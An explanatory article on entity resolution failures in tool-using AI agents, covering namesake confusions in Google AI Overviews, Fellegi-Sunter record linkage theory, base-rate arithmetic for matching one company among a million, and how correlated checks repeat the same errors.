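# Entity resolution failures as a source of confident errors in tool-using agents

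## What it means for an agent to match the wrong entity

Entity resolution is the task of deciding which records, and which words in a request or text, refer to the same thing, such as a person, company, document or event. Statisticians call the matching of records "record linkage". The task comes up wherever people or software must find something by name because it has no reliable identifying number, as in censuses, patent files and library catalogues. It also comes up in AI agents, which are language models that call tools such as web search, databases or email to carry out a request. An agent asked to check a company or write to a colleague must first decide which company or colleague the request is about. If it picks the wrong one, the result will be wrong even if every later step is correct.

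In July 2026, someone searched Google for Anna Mae's, a bakery and restaurant in Millbank, in southern Ontario. The AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from search results, displayed a false claim that the business would close for good on July 31. According to CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery ‘panicked’* (2026), the system had confused it with a bakery of the same name in Illinois. PPC Land (2026), drawing on CBC's reporting, notes that the Illinois bakery really was closing. The Ontario owner spent the following days correcting the rumour by phone and with walk-in customers, and told CTV News that anyone who looked up the bakery's own website would have found nothing about closing.

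A research agent could match the wrong entity without making anything up. If a user asks whether Anna Mae's is still operating, the agent might search for the name, find a real closing announcement for a different shop, report it accurately and link to the page.

An entity is a particular thing in the world, so the shop in Millbank is one entity and the shop in Illinois is another. A mention is the wording that refers to an entity, here "Anna Mae's". A record is a stored description of an entity, such as a row in a business register, a catalogue entry or a web page. The two bakeries are namesakes, which are different entities with the same or nearly the same name. An agent makes a false match when it treats two entities as one, and a missed match when it treats one entity as two. For example, an agent misses a match if it finds a company's filings under its legal name and concludes that they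 are unrelated to the brand the user asked about.

Avoiding one of these errors tends to make the other more likely, and sometimes the right answer can't be determined from the records. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a review of the statistical literature, give an example from the United Nations truth commission on El Salvador's civil war. One record of a death has the name Julian Andres Ramos Rojas, and another has "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date and municipality. The odd spelling most likely comes from scanning a photocopied list, so the two records may describe one man, but they could also describe a father and son. Merging the records might leave a death uncounted, while keeping them separate might count one death twice.

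Shared names are too common for any system to treat as rare. Binette and Steorts report that in MEDLINE, an index of life-science articles, more than two thirds of authors shared a name with at least one other author, and the name "J. Lee" appeared on 15,980 publications. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) reports an average of 4.6 entities per name for 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Those pages exist only for names that several entities share, so the figure measures how many entities share an ambiguous name, not how many names are ambiguous.

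### False matches, invented facts and wrong tool calls

When an agent matches the wrong entity, it attributes a real fact to the wrong subject. A reader who follows the citation for a closing date finds the page and the date on it, but the date belongs to a different entity. This error is harder to catch than an invented date, for which the reader would find either no page or a page without the date.

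An agent that makes enough false matches in one answer can describe somebody who does not exist. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* shows how a request for a biography under a shared name can produce a text in which each claim is true of someone with that name, but no single person fits them all. *AmbigDocs* (2024), a dataset of questions about shared names with documents on several entities for each name, calls an answer "merged" if it lists facts about several entities without telling them apart, and "ambiguous" if it gives a fact about one entity without identifying which. *AmbigDocs* also partly defends the ambiguous answer, on the grounds that when one entity is by far the most likely subject, answering about it can be more useful than declining. That seems right for a question about a famous person, but the argument is weaker for small firms, where the one with the most web pages may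 not be the one the user has in mind.

Some real incidents are hard to classify as either a false match or an invented claim. In January 2026, a user searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview described the shop as "also known as" Medienverlag24 and linked it to unexpected invoices and subscription traps. The publisher and a subsidiary sued. The regional court, LG München I (2026), found that the first source under the summary was a lawyers' warning notice that did not refer to the plaintiffs, which is consistent with a false match. But it also found that none of the linked pages connected the two businesses, so the claim that they were connected was Google's own. "Also known as" was therefore an invented claim, but it is also the claim one would expect from a system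 that had already treated the two businesses as one. Google pointed to genuine customer complaints about the publisher, which the court did not accept as support for the connection. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and planned to appeal. Later Overviews for the same search warned readers not to confuse the two names.

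Agents that act, and do not only answer, add a further distinction. A wrong tool call picks the wrong kind of action, such as deleting a meeting when the user wanted to move it. Moving the wrong meeting is a different failure. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, define it formally. They write an action as ⟨t, B, x⟩, where t is the tool, B is the set of entities the agent has chosen and x is everything else in the call. If t\* is the correct tool and e\* the entity the user meant, then for an action on a single entity e an entity binding failure is the case

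t = t\* and e ≠ e\*.

An agent asked to "email Alex about the launch" can correctly choose the email tool but write to the wrong Alex. A request to send Alex the latest launch document requires the agent to choose both the right recipient and the right document, and getting either wrong spoils the action. An evaluation that checks only whether the agent chose the right tool and filled in valid arguments counts these failures as successes. In one set of tests, the agents never chose the wrong tool, but those that didn't check the target before acting still regularly acted on the wrong entity.

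### The stages of a match

Suppose a registry holds one record for each of 1,000,000 companies. Each record contains a registration number, name, city, sector and status, such as active or dissolved. A user asks an agent whether Halden Foods, a food wholesaler in Leeds, is still trading. (The company is imaginary.) The user gives the name, city and sector but not the registration number, which would identify the correct record. That number is a unique identifier, meaning that two records share it exactly when they refer to the same entity. Other firms in the registry may have the same name in another city, or a nearly identical name in a related sector. The wholesaler may also be listed under a legal name quite unlike its trading name.

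*A Robust and Efficient Pipeline for Enterprise-Level Large-Scale Entity Resolution* (2025) divides the usual workflow into indexing, matching and clustering. Binette and Steorts include an earlier step that aligns the fields of different databases and a final step that merges matched records. An agent handling a single request, like the one about Halden Foods, goes through four stages whether or not anyone designed it to.

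| Stage | In a record linkage project | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve candidates | A cheap rule, such as "same postcode", limits which records go forward | The search query, and the results the tool returns |
| Compare attributes | Software compares name, city and sector field by field | The model's reading of those results |
| Score | A number for each pair of records | Often nothing explicit, only a leaning towards one result |
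| Accept, reject or refer | Thresholds on the score, with a clerk for the doubtful pairs | The identifier in the next tool call, or the link in the answer |

Retrieval exists because comparing every record with every other takes too much computation, as the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. Linkage projects therefore use blocking, which sorts records into groups by a simple rule and compares only records within the same group. Binette and Steorts point out that a simple rule of this kind rests on a strong assumption. It treats the fields it uses as free of error, and any record outside the group automatically becomes a non-match. An agent's search query limits the candidates in the same way. If the tool returns ten results for "Halden Foods Leeds" and the right company would have come eleventh, the agent can't choose it, however carefully it reads the results.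 The result list also gives no indication that anything is missing.

Comparison has to tolerate some noise, but not too much. "Halden Foods Ltd" and "Halden Foods Limited" should match, while "Halden Foods" and "Holden Foods" might be a typing error or two different firms. Linkage software uses explicit measures, such as how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. A language model compares names by reading them in context, which works far better on free text but leaves much less of a record of how it made the comparison. Pages may also omit details the model needs. If a news item about the insolvency of a "Halden Foods" gives no city, the model can easily mistake the lack of conflict with Leeds for agreement.

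The comparisons then feed a match score, which rises most when records agree on something that unrelated records seldom share. The classical procedure accepts pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects pairs that score below a lower one, and sends the rest to clerical review, where a trained person decides. An agent can similarly ask the user or decline to choose when a match is uncertain, but its developers have to build that in. Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a gate between choosing a tool and running it. Each tool comes with a list of required and optional entities. An email tool, for example, requires a recipient, while a thread and an attachment are optional. The gate retrieves candidates for each mention, scores them between 0 and 1, and lets the call run only when every required entity has a concrete identifier with enough supporting evidence. If two people named Alex remain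 plausible, the agent asks the user. Their evaluation treats any action under such true ambiguity as unsafe, because the agent has guessed at something the user never specified.

These ideas are decades older than language models. Halbert Dunn introduced the term record linkage in 1946, for assembling the scattered records of one person's life into a "Book of Life". He saw this as a logistical problem that a birth certificate number and a central index would solve. In 1959, Howard Newcombe and colleagues, who had no such number, used a computer to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to a file of 114,471 marriages. They blocked on a phonetic code for surnames and scored each remaining pair by how much more likely its agreements were in a true match than in a chance pairing. They found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of their links were false. Ivan Fellegi and Alan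 Sunter turned the method into a theory in 1969, centred on the three-way decision. Researchers working on text took up the same problem under the name entity linking, which connects a mention in a sentence to an entry in a knowledge base. Suresh Babu and Indukuri argue that agents differ from these earlier systems mainly in timing, since a wrong choice can immediately set off an irreversible action.

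### Why the error is hard to see

Suppose a user asks about Halden Foods, a wholesaler in Leeds, but the agent picks a restaurant supplier of the same name in Bristol that dissolved last year. The agent passes the Bristol firm's registration number to the registry tool. The number is valid, so the call succeeds and returns the status "dissolved". The agent reports that Halden Foods has dissolved and links to the record. A careful reader who opens the link finds the right name and a status that matches the answer. The reader would have to check whether the record is for the Leeds wholesaler to catch the mistake, and nothing in the answer suggests doing so. This is a confident error, a wrong result without any sign of doubt. If the search returned only one plausible company, there may have been no ambiguity for the agent to report.

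The Munich judges reasoned that users ordinarily had no reason to check the Overview, because it was complete in itself and gave no hint of other possible readings. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that they also distinguished AI summaries from standard search results. That distinction matters for entity resolution too. A list of links leaves the matching to the reader, who sees Bristol beside one result and Leeds beside another, whereas a summary presents a match already made and usually omits the rejected candidates. Following the links would have helped in the Munich case, because the lawyers' notice did not mention the publisher, but in the Halden case the link makes the wrong answer more persuasive.

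Once the agent has chosen the wrong entity, its later steps rely on that choice. It may fetch the Bristol firm's accounts and directors, write a summary, advise the user to cancel an order, send an email and save a note for the next task. Each lookup starts from the same registration number, so the details are consistent because they are all true of the same company. Binette and Steorts warn that ignoring the uncertainty of the matching step can lead to overconfidence and invalid conclusions. Reading the wrong document does less harm than deleting the wrong record, so Suresh Babu and Indukuri give each tool a risk weight.

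A false match can also spread through stored data. *A Robust and Efficient Pipeline for Enterprise-Level Large-Scale Entity Resolution* describes how clustering software groups records that have no direct link but share an intermediary. One false match between the Leeds and Bristol firms can therefore pull in every other record already attached to either. If a merging step then writes a single representative record for the group, it keeps one address and discards the other, which may be the only sign that there were two companies.

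## Theory: how much evidence singles out one entity among many

Suppose an agent finds a record for a Halden Foods in Leeds that sells food wholesale. The record fits everything the user said, but how likely it is to be the right company depends on how many others fit equally well. Fellegi and Sunter gave statisticians a way to calculate this in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, describes their framework as the canonical approach to record linkage.

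### Weights and thresholds

The model compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records refer to the same entity. It is below 1 because people make typing errors, move house and change their names. The u-probability is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records refer to different entities. In *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services*, a study of clinic records in South Africa, Kabudula, Clark and colleagues (2014) explain that the m-probability depends on how accurately people report and record the field, and the u-probability on how many different values the field has and how common each one is.

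If m is 0.9 and u is 1/10 for a company's sector, agreement on the sector is nine times as likely for a true match as for an unrelated company. The model turns such ratios into weights by taking logarithms:

weight when the field agrees = log₂(m / u)

weight when the field disagrees = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Agreement on the sector therefore adds about 3.2 points, and disagreement subtracts about the same. A field that is blank in either record gets a weight of zero, because a blank is not evidence either way. The match score is the sum of the weights. Because adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, the sum is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the whole comparison, and each extra point doubles the odds of a match. This works only if the fields agree or disagree independently of one another, both among true matches and among non-matches; otherwise the sum counts some of the evidence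 twice.

Fellegi and Sunter link pairs whose score is above an upper threshold, reject pairs whose score is below a lower one, and leave the rest for clerical review. The user first limits the share of non-matching pairs that the program may link and the share of matching pairs that it may reject. They prove that, among all rules that respect both limits, ranking pairs by their likelihood ratio leaves the smallest share for clerical review.

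The proof ranks each pattern of agreement, such as "name and city agree, sector differs", by the ratio of its probability among matches to its probability among non-matches. Accepting a pattern links some true matches but also uses up part of the allowance for false ones. Patterns with the highest ratio link the most true matches for a given share of that allowance, so the best rule accepts patterns from the top of the ranking until the allowance runs out. It then rejects patterns from the bottom until it has used up a separate allowance for missed matches. The remaining cases go to manual review. Fellegi and Sunter wanted few of them because manual review was expensive, and thought a linkage that left many would be "of doubtful utility".

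William Winkler of the US Census Bureau points out in *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model* (2000) that the Fellegi-Sunter rule is optimal only if one knows the probabilities in the likelihood ratio. These are the probabilities of whole patterns of agreement, and assuming that the fields are independent is a practical way to compute them from each field's m and u. Fellegi and Sunter warned that the weights lose their meaning as probabilities when the fields are not independent, but they believed the linkage would still work well if the files contained enough identifying information.

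The limits in the theorem also apply to pairs of records, not to the links that the program accepts. A search for one company in a registry of a million compares nearly a million non-matching pairs, so a limit of one false match per million such pairs allows about one false match per request. Fellegi and Sunter state in an appendix that the theorem does not use the prior probability of a match (its probability before anyone compares the fields), but that the prior would matter if the aim were to minimise the overall chance of error. A user who wants to know whether the agent has the right company is asking about that overall chance, so the answer depends on the prior.

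### Where m and u come from

We can estimate m and u by counting if we have labelled pairs, whose true status is already known. If 900 out of 1,000 known matches agree on the city, then m for the city is about 0.9. But labelled matches take a lot of work to collect. With one true match per million pairs, a clerk who examined pairs at random would expect to read a million of them to find one. Fellegi and Sunter thought a labelled sample would be difficult to obtain and would serve best as an occasional check on other methods.

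The u-probability is easier to estimate, because almost all pairs are non-matches. The chance that an unrelated company has a particular name is very nearly the share of companies in the registry with that name. Estimating m without labels is harder. Fellegi and Sunter showed that, with three fields, one can count seven proportions directly from the two files, such as how often all three fields agree and how often the name agrees regardless of the other fields. There are seven unknowns, an m and a u for each field and the number of true matches, so the equations have a solution. The method works because coincidences on independent fields seldom occur together. If one unrelated pair in 20 agrees on the city and one in 10 on the sector, only one in 200 should agree on both. If many more pairs than that agree on both, the surplus must come from true matches.

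With more fields, linkage programs generally use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The program starts with rough guesses for m, u and the share of pairs that match, and uses them to calculate the probability that each pair matches. It then re-estimates m and u by counting agreements, treating a pair with a match probability of 0.8 as 0.8 of a match and 0.2 of a non-match. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. It may settle on values that are better than any nearby alternative but not the best overall.

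Large projects have relied on estimates of this kind. The US Census Bureau matched the 1990 census to a follow-up survey using parameters computed only from the two files, as Winkler and Thibaudeau describe in *An Application of the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*. They illustrated the method on a 1988 rehearsal for which they knew the true matches. Kabudula and colleagues ran EM on a problem with more than a billion possible pairs and checked the result against 623 fingerprint-confirmed matches. Their best fully automatic procedure first linked people on national ID or telephone numbers where it could. It found 83.6% of the confirmed matches, and 95.1% of its links were correct.

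An agent handling one request can't estimate m or u this way, because a single mention of Halden Foods doesn't give it a set of pairs to learn from. It could still estimate u by counting names in the registry, but m would have to come from experience with similar data.

### One company among a million

Suppose that the Leeds wholesaler is certainly somewhere in the registry of 1,000,000 companies. Let m be 0.9 for each of the three fields, and let u be 1/50,000 for the name, 1/20 for the city and 1/10 for the sector. The agent finds a record that agrees on all three. The likelihood ratio is

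(0.9 × 50,000) × (0.9 × 20) × (0.9 × 10) = 45,000 × 18 × 9 = 7,290,000.

Before the comparison, the odds that any particular record was the right one were about 1 to 1,000,000. Bayes' theorem multiplies those prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which gives posterior odds of 7.29 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. In weights, the name contributes 15.46 points, the city 4.17 and the sector 3.17, for a total of 22.80. With a million records, it takes 19.93 points to reach even odds, so this seemingly high total is less than three points above even odds.

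Now suppose the name is ten times as common, so u for the name is 1/5,000. The likelihood ratio falls to 729,000, the posterior odds to 0.729 and the probability of a match to 0.42. The record agrees with the request as before, but it is now more likely to be the wrong company than the right one.

Counting the other companies that happen to agree on every field makes the reason easier to see. With the rarer name, about 20 other companies in the registry are called Halden Foods. One in 20 of those is in Leeds, and one in ten of those in Leeds is in the right sector, which leaves 0.1 companies on average. The right company's record agrees on all three fields with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. Dividing 0.729 by 0.1 gives the odds of 7.29 to 1. With the more common name, 200 other companies share the name, ten of them are in Leeds, and one of those ten is in the right sector, so the odds are 0.729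 to 1.

The wholesaler may also be missing from the registry, for instance if it is a sole trader and the registry lists only companies. If there is a 50% chance that the wholesaler is listed, the prior odds are half as large, and the two probabilities fall from 0.88 to 0.78 and from 0.42 to 0.27.

All these figures are for a single record considered on its own. An agent could be more confident if it searched the entire registry and found no other record that agreed on all three fields. The record could then be wrong only if exactly one impostor existed and the right company's record was absent or disagreed on at least one field. The last two rows of the table give the figures for this case when the number of impostors is treated as random, with the averages above.

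| | Rarer name (u = 1/50,000) | Commoner name (u = 1/5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of impostors | 0.1 | 1 |
| Match probability, company certainly in the registry | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Match probability, 50% chance it is in the registry | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Certainly in the registry, and no other record agrees fully | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 50% chance it is in the registry, and no other record agrees fully | 0.85 | 0.36 |

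The best available candidate may therefore still be unlikely to be the right one. In the bottom right-hand case, a record agrees with the user on every field and no other record in the registry fits as well, yet it is wrong almost two times out of three. An agent that always takes the top result will pick it anyway. An agent that has seen only ten search results also can't assume the better odds in the last two rows, because it doesn't know whether an eleventh record would fit just as well.

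With the same numbers, a missing detail makes a large difference. If the record with the rarer name gives no city, the city adds nothing to the score, and the match probability falls from 0.88 to 0.29 even though nothing in the record conflicts with the request. If the record instead puts the wholesaler in Bristol, the probability is 0.04.

Real linkages run into similar difficulties. When Germany introduced a personal tax number after 2007, officials could not uniquely assign an average of 23.5% of the entries from the available data, according to a parliamentary inquiry cited in Schnell and Weiand's *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026). Some of these failures presumably came from errors in the data rather than from namesakes. Because Germany's 2031 census is to rely on linking official registers, Schnell and Weiand also simulated errors and outdated entries in those registers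 for an artificial population of about 80 million people. Some of their plausible scenarios produced between 500,000 and 1,000,000 missed matches for each register.

### Rare names and near matches

A program that used one average u for all names would report the same probability for the rarer and the more common Halden Foods. It would be overconfident about common names and too cautious about rare ones. *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, a 1959 paper by Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues on British Columbia's records, had already dealt with this by giving each value of a field its own weight. Agreement that both husband and wife were born in British Columbia is weak evidence that two records describe the same couple, while agreement that he was born in Switzerland and she in New Zealand is strong evidence.

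Under their formula, agreement on a birthplace shared by a fraction p of people is worth −log₂ p points. Two records of the same person will both show that birthplace with probability close to p, while two unrelated records will both show it with probability p², so the ratio is 1/p. A birthplace shared by half the population is worth one point, and one shared by only one person in a thousand is worth about ten. Fellegi and Sunter worked out the equivalent for surnames, allowing for misreported, changed and missing names. They noted that a program needs separate entries only for the common names and can group the rest.

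Newcombe and colleagues also found that nearly 80% of the couples' pairs of phonetic surname codes occurred only once in the marriage file. When they added the couples' ages to the comparison, false links caused by too little information fell from 1.2% of all links to 0.23%. They warned, though, that false links would grow in direct proportion to the number of marriages in the file. The same is true in the registry example, where doubling the number of companies doubles the expected number of impostors while the record stays the same.

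Additional facts help less when they repeat what the program already has. In South Africa, Kabudula and colleagues added the first name of another member of the patient's household. Among their purely probabilistic procedures, the highest share of true matches found rose from about 75% to 81%, and the highest share of links that were correct rose from 92% to 95%. Also adding that person's surname made the results worse, perhaps because it was so often the same as the patient's.

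Names can also agree in part. Programs usually measure how similar two strings are and treat each band of similarity as a separate outcome with its own m and u. A common measure is Jaro–Winkler similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the strings share letters in a similar order, especially at the start. Suppose a slightly misspelt name appears in 4% of true matches, and one unrelated company in 5,000 has a name that close to "Halden Foods". A near match on the name has a likelihood ratio of 200. Taken on its own, a "Holden Foods" that agrees on city and sector would have a match probability of only about 0.03, because among a million companies a different firm with a similar name is much more likely than a typing error.

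Where to put the cutoff between similar and different is partly an empirical question. Kabudula and colleagues got markedly worse results when they required identical names or accepted any similarity above 0.7 than when they set the cutoff at 0.9. Dasanaike found that moving the cutoff for full agreement from 0.94 to 0.90 changed the results by less than a point on American voter records. He also shows how string comparison can fail, since "Robert" and "Roberta" have a similarity of 0.97 although they are probably different people, while "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50.

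Language models are much better at this part of the task, since their training text mentions the same people and companies under many different spellings. Dasanaike linked names of people, organisations and places in six languages to their English forms. He scored each method by F1, which combines the share of links that are correct (precision) with the share of true matches found (recall). The two Fellegi–Sunter programs he tried, fastLink and Splink, averaged 5.5% and 3.7%. His own method, EnsembleLink, which combines small language models with string comparison, reached 75.9%. A language model might likewise match a wholesaler's legal name to its trading name even when the two look nothing alike.

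### What a same-or-different judgement leaves out

A language model can recognise that two names could refer to one company without knowing how many other companies the name could refer to. When a developer shows the model two records and asks whether they describe the same entity, the prompt usually omits the size of the registry, the number of companies in it with the same name, and the chance that the right company is missing from it. The model may have learned from its training data that Smith is a common surname, but it is unlikely to have learned how many firms called Halden Foods a particular registry holds.

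Older matching software can have the same weakness. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and national ID numbers, but a rule-based matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1. Smith and colleagues also tested language models on pairs of records from sanctions lists and company registers, and the best one, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 99%.

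That result is impressive, but 76.9% of the pairs in the dataset were true matches, so a program that always answered "same" would have had an F1 of 87%. The default prompt suited this high match rate because it told the model to answer "same" unless it found an explicit conflict, and not to treat a missing field as evidence of difference. Not counting a missing field against a match is sound, and Fellegi and Sunter's zero weight does the same. On a large registry, however, it would be a mistake to accept a match merely because nothing contradicts it, as with the Halden Foods record that gives no city.

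The 99% would change with a different mix of candidates. GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 3.9% of the non-matching pairs. Suppose an agent retrieves ten records, one right and nine wrong, and the wrong ones are as hard to reject as those in the dataset. GPT-4o would accept the right record 99% of the time, but it would also accept an average of 0.35 wrong records for every ten retrieved. About a quarter of its accepted matches would then be false, compared with about 1% in the original test, even though it would judge each pair just as accurately.

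Dasanaike's voter experiment shows a similar effect in practice. He used EnsembleLink to link voters who had changed address to a file of a million voter records, by name and year of birth alone. EnsembleLink uses rerankers, which are language models that read a query and a candidate together and score how well they match. When every voter had a record in the file, linking the top candidate whenever the rerankers gave it a probability of at least 0.5 produced an F1 of 97.8%. After Dasanaike removed the true record for one voter in five, F1 fell to 89.2% with the same cutoff, because the program linked too many voters who no longer had a record. A cutoff chosen on labelled data for the task gave 96.1%.

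fastLink and Splink scored 95.1% and 93.5% on the file with missing voters, using their own cutoffs of 0.5. This is probably because they use the files to estimate how common matches are, whereas a reranker scores each pair from its text. EnsembleLink does make one related correction by lowering the similarity scores of records that are close to many different queries.

The older programs don't always do better. With cutoffs chosen on labelled data, Splink still linked 8.8% of the voters who had no record, against 6.5% for EnsembleLink. A third method, fuzzylink, linked only 1.0%. It uses GPT-5.2 to label pairs from the files, then fits a statistical model to those labels. That may help because the labelled pairs come from the population being matched and include some people in it who share a name.

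Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied how well language models match profiles that belong to the same person, and derived a formula for the effect of missing matches. Let π be the share of queries that have a true match among the candidates. Among those queries, let T be the share that the system matches correctly and W the share that it matches to the wrong candidate. Among the queries with no true match, let F be the share for which it picks someone anyway. Then

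precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

For example, if T is 0.9, W is 0.05 and F is 0.2, precision is 95% when every query has a match and 78% when only half do. Lermen and colleagues found that, at a given precision, their systems could match a smaller share of people as the number of candidates grew or true matches became rarer, but that share did not fall to zero. So a language model's scores can still be useful when matches are rare, if the cutoff is strict enough for the population and the system can decline to pick anyone.

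The older evidence is mixed on whether a language model could do the base-rate calculation itself. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models update their beliefs, summarises earlier work as showing that language models struggle with Bayesian reasoning. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than 5,000 trials and found that they performed about as well as people, though they applied rules more rigidly. Human performance is a weak standard here, because people often neglect base rates. Both models are also far behind the best ones of late 2026, which should have no difficulty with the Halden arithmetic once they have its numbers.

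These experiments test only indirectly whether a model accounts for common names without being told to. A direct test would show the model the same two records each time and vary only the number of namesakes in the file. If the prompt omitted that number, even a perfect reasoner would have to guess it. An agent could often look it up by checking how many companies in the registry share the name before deciding which one the user meant.

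## Theory: why separate checks repeat the same mistake

The calculation for Halden Foods assumed that the fields are conditionally independent. For example, among records of other companies, a match on name and city should not make a match on sector more likely. This assumption is often false for company records. A firm called Halden Foods is more likely than most to sell food, and firms that share a name and a city may belong to one family or group.

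Suppose that other firms called Halden Foods in Leeds share the wholesaler's sector 60% of the time instead of 10%. There is still one such firm on average, so the expected number of impostors that agree on all three fields rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The odds that the agent has the right record fall from 7.29 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1 (0.729 / 0.6), and the probability from 0.88 to 0.55. Agreement on the sector is worth 0.6 points instead of 3.2. A program that assumes independence would still report 0.88. Its u of 1/10 is correct for companies in general, so checking each of its numbers separately would not reveal the mistake.

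### Fields that agree together

Binette and Steorts credit Smith and Newcombe with first remarking, in 1975, that the independence assumption may fail in practice. *The Discrimination Power of Dependency Structures in Record Linkage* (Thibaudeau, 1992) measured the failure on the St. Louis records from the 1988 census rehearsal, for which the true matches were known. The program used blocking, comparing only people whose surnames began with the same letter and who lived within the same few streets. Among pairs of different people, agreement on the surname and agreement on the house number had a correlation of 0.75. Two people in the same area with the same surname are often relatives living in one house, so they also share a street and a telephone number. Blocking strengthened the correlation because it discarded most pairs of strangers and kept the relatives. Thibaudeau expected similar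 patterns in business records.

The usual remedy is a log-linear model, which predicts how many record pairs will show each pattern of agreement. Under independence, the logarithm of that number is a sum of separate terms for each field. To allow for dependence between fields j and k, a statistician adds an interaction term:

λⱼₖ yⱼ yₖ

Here yⱼ is 1 if field j agrees and 0 otherwise, so the term counts only when both fields agree. Its value can differ between true matches and non-matches. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because the true match status of each pair is unobserved. A related random-effects model gives each pair a hidden quantity that raises or lowers the chance of agreement on several fields at once.

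Thibaudeau added interactions between surname, house number, street and telephone number. When at most 0.5% of links could be false, the model with interactions found 9,012 of the 9,823 true matches, compared with 6,404 for the model that assumed independence. When the limit was 3%, the two models found almost the same number.

Choosing the interactions is harder when nobody knows the true matches. Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, compare the observed correlation between each pair of fields with the correlation the independent model predicts. They add an interaction where the two differ by more than about 0.05, then refit the model. In an Indiana health department's registry, this method selected the pair telephone number and postcode, and declared matches fell from 1,152 to 1,082. They did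 not check whether the 70 lost matches were false.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Conditional Dependence in Latent Class Models for Probabilistic Record Linkage*, checked their results against manual reviews of patient records from two hospitals. Among pairs with the same social security number, the reviewers found that 97% were true matches, while the independent model estimated 44%. The pairs it classed as non-matches agreed on surname 79% of the time and on sex 97%, so most of them must have been two records of the same person. These patients had probably moved, or had a record with no telephone number, which the program treated as a disagreement.

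The independent model ranked pairs much better than it estimated probabilities. It scored a random true match above a random non-match about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for the models with interactions. On a second set of pairs with stronger fields, such as full dates of birth, every model exceeded 99%. In simulations, dependence did the most harm when nearly all or very few pairs matched, and when the fields were weak. A model with the wrong interactions could do worse than one with none, which is why Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) call it critical to identify the right ones.

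An agent looking for one company among a million is close to the worst case, because hardly any records match and the user may have supplied only a few weak details. But the agent doesn't need a log-linear model if the registry lets it count the companies that agree on name, city and sector together, because that count already reflects any dependence between the fields.

### Two systems that agree

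A second check works like another field. Its approval multiplies the odds by the chance that it would approve the right record, divided by the chance that it would approve a wrong record that had already passed the first check. If a checker approves 95% of right records and 5% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's, its approval multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the probability for Halden Foods from 0.55 to 0.96. If it only compares the same name, city and sector again, a wrong company that agrees on all three will pass as easily as the right one, and the probability stays at 0.55.

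Huang and Johnsson, in *Enhancing Record Linkage Production Data Quality*, propose relying on such agreement on a large scale. They work for ADI, a firm that has patented the method, and suggest the 2030 US census as a possible use. Two linkage systems process the same files, the program accepts every result on which they agree, and trained analysts decide the rest. In their example, two files of 1,000 records contain 1,000 matching pairs and 999,000 non-matching ones. One system makes 10 false matches and the other makes 20. If the errors are independent, the expected number of false matches that both systems make is

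999,000 × (10 / 999,000) × (20 / 999,000) ≈ 0.0002.

If the second system instead repeats half of the first one's false matches, they share five. That is about 25,000 times as many, and no analyst will see them.

The lower figure is implausible because it treats all 999,000 pairs as equally likely to cause an error. Almost all of them describe obviously different people, whom neither system would link. Suppose every false match comes from 40 pairs of close namesakes, and the systems err independently within those 40. They would then share 10 × 20 / 40 = 5 false matches. Two systems with different designs can therefore repeat each other's errors because the same pairs are hard for both.

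ADI's own simulation had the same problem. It linked about 1,000 simulated census responses to simulated tax returns, and 2.5% of the main respondents had exactly the same name as another. The two systems made 9 and 15 false matches. Two false matches remained even when a simulated analyst resolved every disagreement correctly, so both systems must have made them. If the systems' errors were independent, the expected number of shared false matches would be about 0.0001. Agreement between the systems was therefore far weaker evidence than Huang and Johnsson's calculation implies. The procedure still helped, as 60 manual reviews reduced the first system's false matches from nine to two and its missed matches from 22 to none. Huang and Johnsson also recommend choosing systems that make different errors.

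Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the general case. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two checkers accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The rate of shared errors can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, so ADI's example allows at most 10 shared false matches. Five shared false matches correspond to a ρ of about 0.35. Halving both error rates would cut the first term to a quarter but the second only to about half. As systems improve, shared errors therefore fall more slowly than they would if the checks were independent.

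### How agents come to share an error

An agent may read several sources that copied one another. Suppose a trade directory confuses the Leeds wholesaler with its dissolved namesake in Bristol, and two other websites copy the entry. An agent that finds all three pages has three citations but only one piece of evidence, because the copies would match the directory whether it was right or wrong.

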